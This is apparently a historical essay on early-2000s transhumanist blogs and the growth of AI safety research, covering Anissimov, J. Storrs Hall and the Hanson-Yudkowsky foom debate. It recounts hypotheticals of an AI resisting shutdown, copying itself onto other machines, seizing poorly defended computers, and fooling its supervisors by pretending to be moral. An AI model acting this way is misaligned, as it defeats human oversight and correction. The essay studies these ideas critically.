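Anissimov was also arguing with Futurisms. The Futurisms contributor who answered Munkittrick complained of Anissimov's "ongoing effort to winkle out the hidden theological agenda" behind the blog. The recommendation in First Things shows that Futurisms appealed to some religious readers, but is not evidence of a hidden agenda. The contributor wanted transhumanists to learn from Montaigne and Plato as well as the Catholic saint Thomas More. Bowermaster and Anissimov shared an opponent, but there is no evidence that they coordinated their replies.

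### The last FastForward Radio

Bowermaster and Gordon announced on the final edition of FastForward Radio that a new series, The World Transformed, would follow. According to a notice on The World Transformed the next day, The Speculist would take the same name and most of the blogging would move to that site. The notice called the new project "the sequel to both The Speculist and FastForward Radio".

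The notice is dated January 2012, which is almost certainly a mistake for January 2013. According to the notice, the last special series had ended "well over a year ago", but that series began only in June 2011. Danaylov was also a guest on FastForward Radio, still under its old name, in December 2012. The Speculist therefore probably kept its name for a little over nine years.

The new show was running by February 2013, when Bowermaster and Gordon devoted an episode to what people should worry about. Bowermaster introduced it in *What Are You Scared Of?* (2013) with a half-joking list that included climate change, killer viruses, economic collapse and a "zombie apocalypse", but not AI.

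## What these blogs said about AI risk, and how AI safety research grew

### Bowermaster and Gordon on AI

Bowermaster and Gordon discussed the dangers of AI on their show at least once, in an episode that began with an article in The Economist on why people should move forward with AI, but cautiously. According to the notice on The World Transformed, the article was striking because it was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of things people can do, and because it "takes the idea of AI seriously and points out the risks". The notice is undated but probably comes from 2013 or later. The two men seem to have been pleased that a mainstream magazine had caught up, so they presumably knew about the risks already, though it is unclear which risks they had in mind.

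Their February 2013 episode on what to worry about is less helpful. Bowermaster's introduction named only a few fears, but he directed listeners to Edge magazine's large collection of answers to "What Should We Be Worried About?", so the conversation may have covered many more.

On 7 August 2018 they discussed an experiment in which people found it harder to switch off a robot that begged them not to. They asked whether this proved that robots could easily manipulate people or gave hope that people would treat sentient robots well. Vinge had raised the danger of manipulation in 1993.

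This limited evidence doesn't establish what either man thought about superhuman AI. It is unknown whether either discussed Friendly AI or the danger of giving a machine the wrong goals. Their views can't be inferred from their general optimism about technology, because Anissimov was at least as optimistic and still thought superhuman AI could threaten human survival.

Anissimov's ideas about AI reached readers of The Speculist through an interview it published with him. The interview was mainly about healthy life extension but also covered AI and transhumanism, according to Fight Aging!'s *Interview With Michael Anissimov*. Fight Aging! introduced him only as a director of the Immortality Institute, a nonprofit, so the interview probably took place before he started Accelerating Future. He started it in 2006, according to *Michael Anissimov on Singularity Without Compromise* (Socrates, 2010).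 If so, he was in touch with The Speculist at least three years before he appeared on FastForward Radio.

### Anissimov's warning

Anissimov wanted superintelligence to arrive, as he made clear in the remarks that Amor Mundi attacked in 2009. His argument for fearing it is preserved in *waiting for our post-singularity robot overlords* (2011), an attack by the programmer Greg Fish in World of Weird Things. Anissimov argued that intelligence was the most powerful force anyone knew of, so a greater intelligence would be both a huge threat and a huge opportunity for lesser ones, whose survival would depend on its "whims". He thought humans had eliminated the other hominids in the same way.

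To explain why a machine would do harm, Anissimov quoted the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who gave the example of a chess-playing robot. A robot built only to win at chess cannot win while it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. More computers would improve its play, so it also has a reason to break into other machines and copy itself onto them. Nobody needs to program in these aims, because they follow from almost any goal pursued hard enough. Omohundro concluded that such a robot would be dangerous unless it was designed very carefully. Yudkowsky's Friendly AI was meant to solve the same problem through the design of the machine's goals.

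In *Steve Omohundro on AI Risks*, the investor who blogs as Peter (2008) thought Omohundro's version of the argument was more likely than Yudkowsky's to convince mainstream researchers, because it was better organised and hardly depended on how fast AI would improve.

Fish objected that modern humans had outcompeted and interbred with the Neanderthals, not simply wiped them out. This corrects the history but is not very reassuring, since the Neanderthals still disappeared as a separate people. His better argument about the off switch was that a robot's program runs several layers above the hardware and would have no information about the settings that control shutdown unless a programmer told it how to reach them. That was a reasonable description of ordinary software in 2011, but the argument is weaker for a system that learns for itself. Today's AI models have learned a great deal about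 computers from text without a programmer specifying it.

A commenter whom Fish addressed as Michael, presumably Anissimov, asked whether AI would never surpass humans in general, "not in a million years". Fish refused to answer until he had seen the machine's architecture and original goal. He had a point, because nobody could test a safety measure on a hypothetical machine, but Michael could ask whether such a machine was possible without knowing its design.

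A similar worry appeared on Nanodot, probably in late 2009. In a post called "Intelligence and the Chinese Room", the Foresight Institute quoted a "Michael A.", who feared that people who denied real differences in intelligence would ignore the risks from human-equivalent AI. This sounds like Anissimov, but the name is too common and the argument too general to identify him.

### J. Storrs Hall and the supervision of AI

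Hall, the former Foresight Institute president who appeared on Bowermaster and Gordon's show in 2011, had been writing about runaway AI for years. *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* (Hall, 2006) began with the cost of hardware. Estimates of the computing power needed to match a person ranged from 10 to 10,000 teraops (trillions of operations per second). In 2010, $1,000 would buy about one teraop, so the $1 million a company might pay for a good decision-maker would buy about 1,000. By the lower estimates, the hardware was already affordable and only the program was missing.

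He therefore thought runaway AI was "quite possibly the first of the 'big' problems to hit", since it did not depend on molecular manufacturing. He expected strong AI to appear first in corporate management, where its makers would probably program it to compete and leave ethics until later. Hall did not think rules would be enough to contain it, because a system that learns also modifies itself and would probably find its way around the limits people set, as people and corporations already do with laws.

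Hall's remedy was to supervise AIs. He compared a government to a giant computer program "with guns", made of rules that lead people to do things they would not do alone. Governments had killed on a vast scale when one person or a small group controlled them. Western democracies behaved better because millions of voters each had a little influence and nobody had much. Hall thought an AI did not need its own connection to the will of the people as long as the systems supervising it had one. He also argued that where everyone is always watching, being moral is easier than pretending to be, because pretending takes extra effort and may fail.

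The weakness of this plan is that it depends on the supervisors being able to catch an AI that is pretending. An AI much more intelligent than its supervisors might be able to pretend easily, with little risk of discovery. Hall partly anticipated this when he wrote that the intelligence of government itself would have to change.

Hall was less worried about a single AI getting far ahead of the rest. In his book *Beyond AI* he called the idea of one AI gaining control of the world by its own efforts "ludicrous". Peter (2007), who reviewed the book in a post also titled *Beyond AI*, called this his biggest disappointment. Hall had relied on evolution to favour AIs that cooperate, but had admitted that large differences in ability could remove that pressure. Peter agreed that some imagined takeoffs were improbably fast, but argued that most of the book's discussion of ethics would become irrelevant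 if some AIs improved faster than others for long enough. He was unsure whether learning to trade with humans would have saved the Neanderthals.

Hall did expect AI to start improving itself soon. His essay *Foresight — with Peripheral Vision*, probably written in late 2008, distinguished useful products from "autogenous" ones, which help to build their own successors. A satellite navigation unit would have astonished the AI researchers of the 1960s, he wrote, but owning one doesn't help anyone build the next AI device. He expected AI to become autogenous within a decade, and nanotechnology in the decade after that. Almost everything would then change as fast as computer chips had been improving. That would be very fast for an economy, but it would still give people years to respond.

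### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began arguing about this kind of feedback loop on the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts. They used "foom" to mean an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson opened on 12 November with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. It keeps the improvements secret and uses each generation to build the next, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He noted that tools often improve one another in bursts, but the bursts usually run out quickly, and no more than three bursts in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

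The next day Hanson gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who in 1962 had proposed using computers to build rapidly improving tools. Engelbart's team went on to develop the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, and showed them to a thousand computer professionals in 1968. Hanson thought that if any team could have got far ahead of the rest of the world by improving its own tools, it was this one. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AIs to do better.

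Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop had been too weak. Better software helped the team write and share documents, but the people designing the next version still had the same brains. An AI that improved its own ability to design AI would be improving the designer. Yudkowsky used "recursivity" to mean the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. He thought recursivity and the advantages that build up from earlier wins explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. An AI could also seize poorly defended computers on the Internet and keep other AIs out of them.

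How much an AI gains from improving itself depends on the strength of the loop. Suppose it finds a 10% improvement, and each improvement leads to another half as large. The gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, which add up to only 20%. If each improvement leads to a slightly larger one, the gains keep growing until the AI reaches an outside limit, such as a shortage of hardware. Hanson's history of short-lived bursts suggests that loops are usually the weaker kind. Yudkowsky could reply that no earlier loop had included the intelligence doing the improving.

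But even a strong loop does not guarantee one winner, because if rivals can copy each improvement, they all speed up together. On 16 November Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. A lead grows when success depends on a few crucial choices or when earlier wins make later ones easier. It shrinks when information leaks, when firms share standards, or when they need one another's products. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, but farming and industry spread much more evenly. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily, which he thought was a good sign for the future.

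The two men drew different lessons for safety. Hanson listed conditions that keep competitors close together, and advised people who feared a single dominant winner to encourage them. Yudkowsky accepted the list but objected to Hanson calling it "friendliness". He wrote that a mind could be far more powerful than any other and still be Friendly if its final values kept it from killing people or ordering them about. If one AI was likely to pull ahead, its builders had to get those values right before they switched it on, because no rival would be strong enough to correct a mistake. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood "recursivity", and did not see why AIs should build up a greater advantage than teams of people with tools.

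The race in 2026 looks more like Hanson's picture, with several companies competing and none far ahead. But kmoptimal pointed out that every major American AI company now openly aims to use AI to speed up AI development, and that people were still involved in the process in mid-2026. The part of the argument about AI improving AI without people remains unsettled.

### From the Singularity Institute to AI safety research

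Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000. He began writing on Overcoming Bias in 2006, and in 2009 his essays there became the core of a new community site, LessWrong. Many of these essays, known as the Sequences, were about how to reason rather than about AI. One contributor to *conversation among cade metz michael vassar jessica taylor* suspected that Yudkowsky had to "back up" to reasoning because people kept dismissing his ideas about AI as a kind of religion.

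Yudkowsky also published academic work. The biographical entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky* lists a chapter on AI as a global risk in a 2008 Oxford University Press volume that Bostrom co-edited, and a paper on Friendly AI at an AGI conference in August 2011. Hall published academic work too, but without the institute. Hall's *Curriculum Vitae* lists "Ethics for Machines" in a Cambridge University Press book from May 2011.

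Outsiders pressed the institute to set out its case more clearly. In *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel accepted that advanced AI might threaten human survival, but complained that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear argument for the institute's stronger claim. The argument he pieced together himself was that an advanced AI without a provably Friendly design would probably improve too fast for anyone to control. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* gives another outsider's version of the institute's argument. In this version, someone may build an AI vastly more intelligent than people within 20 to 100 years. It would probably have a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes, and would try to get the highest score. People would be unable to stop it, so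 the rule would have to fit reasonably well with what they want.

By January 2012 the institute's work had a more familiar name, "AGI safety", which the introduction to *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) used to describe it. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, opened by listing what he and Goertzel agreed on. They both thought that involuntary death was bad, that the right technology could prevent it, and that people could improve themselves by merging with machines. Bowermaster's readers would have recognised these ideas, though the two men went on to discuss AI.

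In 2013 the institute, newly renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the Overcoming Bias debate as a book, together with a technical report by Yudkowsky on the same question. In 2015, according to the podcast *The Scouts*, Yudkowsky and Bostrom attended a meeting with people who were trying to build AGI, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, who helped start OpenAI that year.

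The Speculist's known connections to this history are through its guests, chiefly Anissimov and Peterson. Their interviews could have led people to the institute, but there is no sign that the interviews influenced its research. No known post connects The Speculist with the debate on Overcoming Bias, and no AI safety researcher is known to have credited the blog with introducing them to the subject. The podcaster kmoptimal, who started his show in late 2006, did not mention The Speculist when he looked back on those years.
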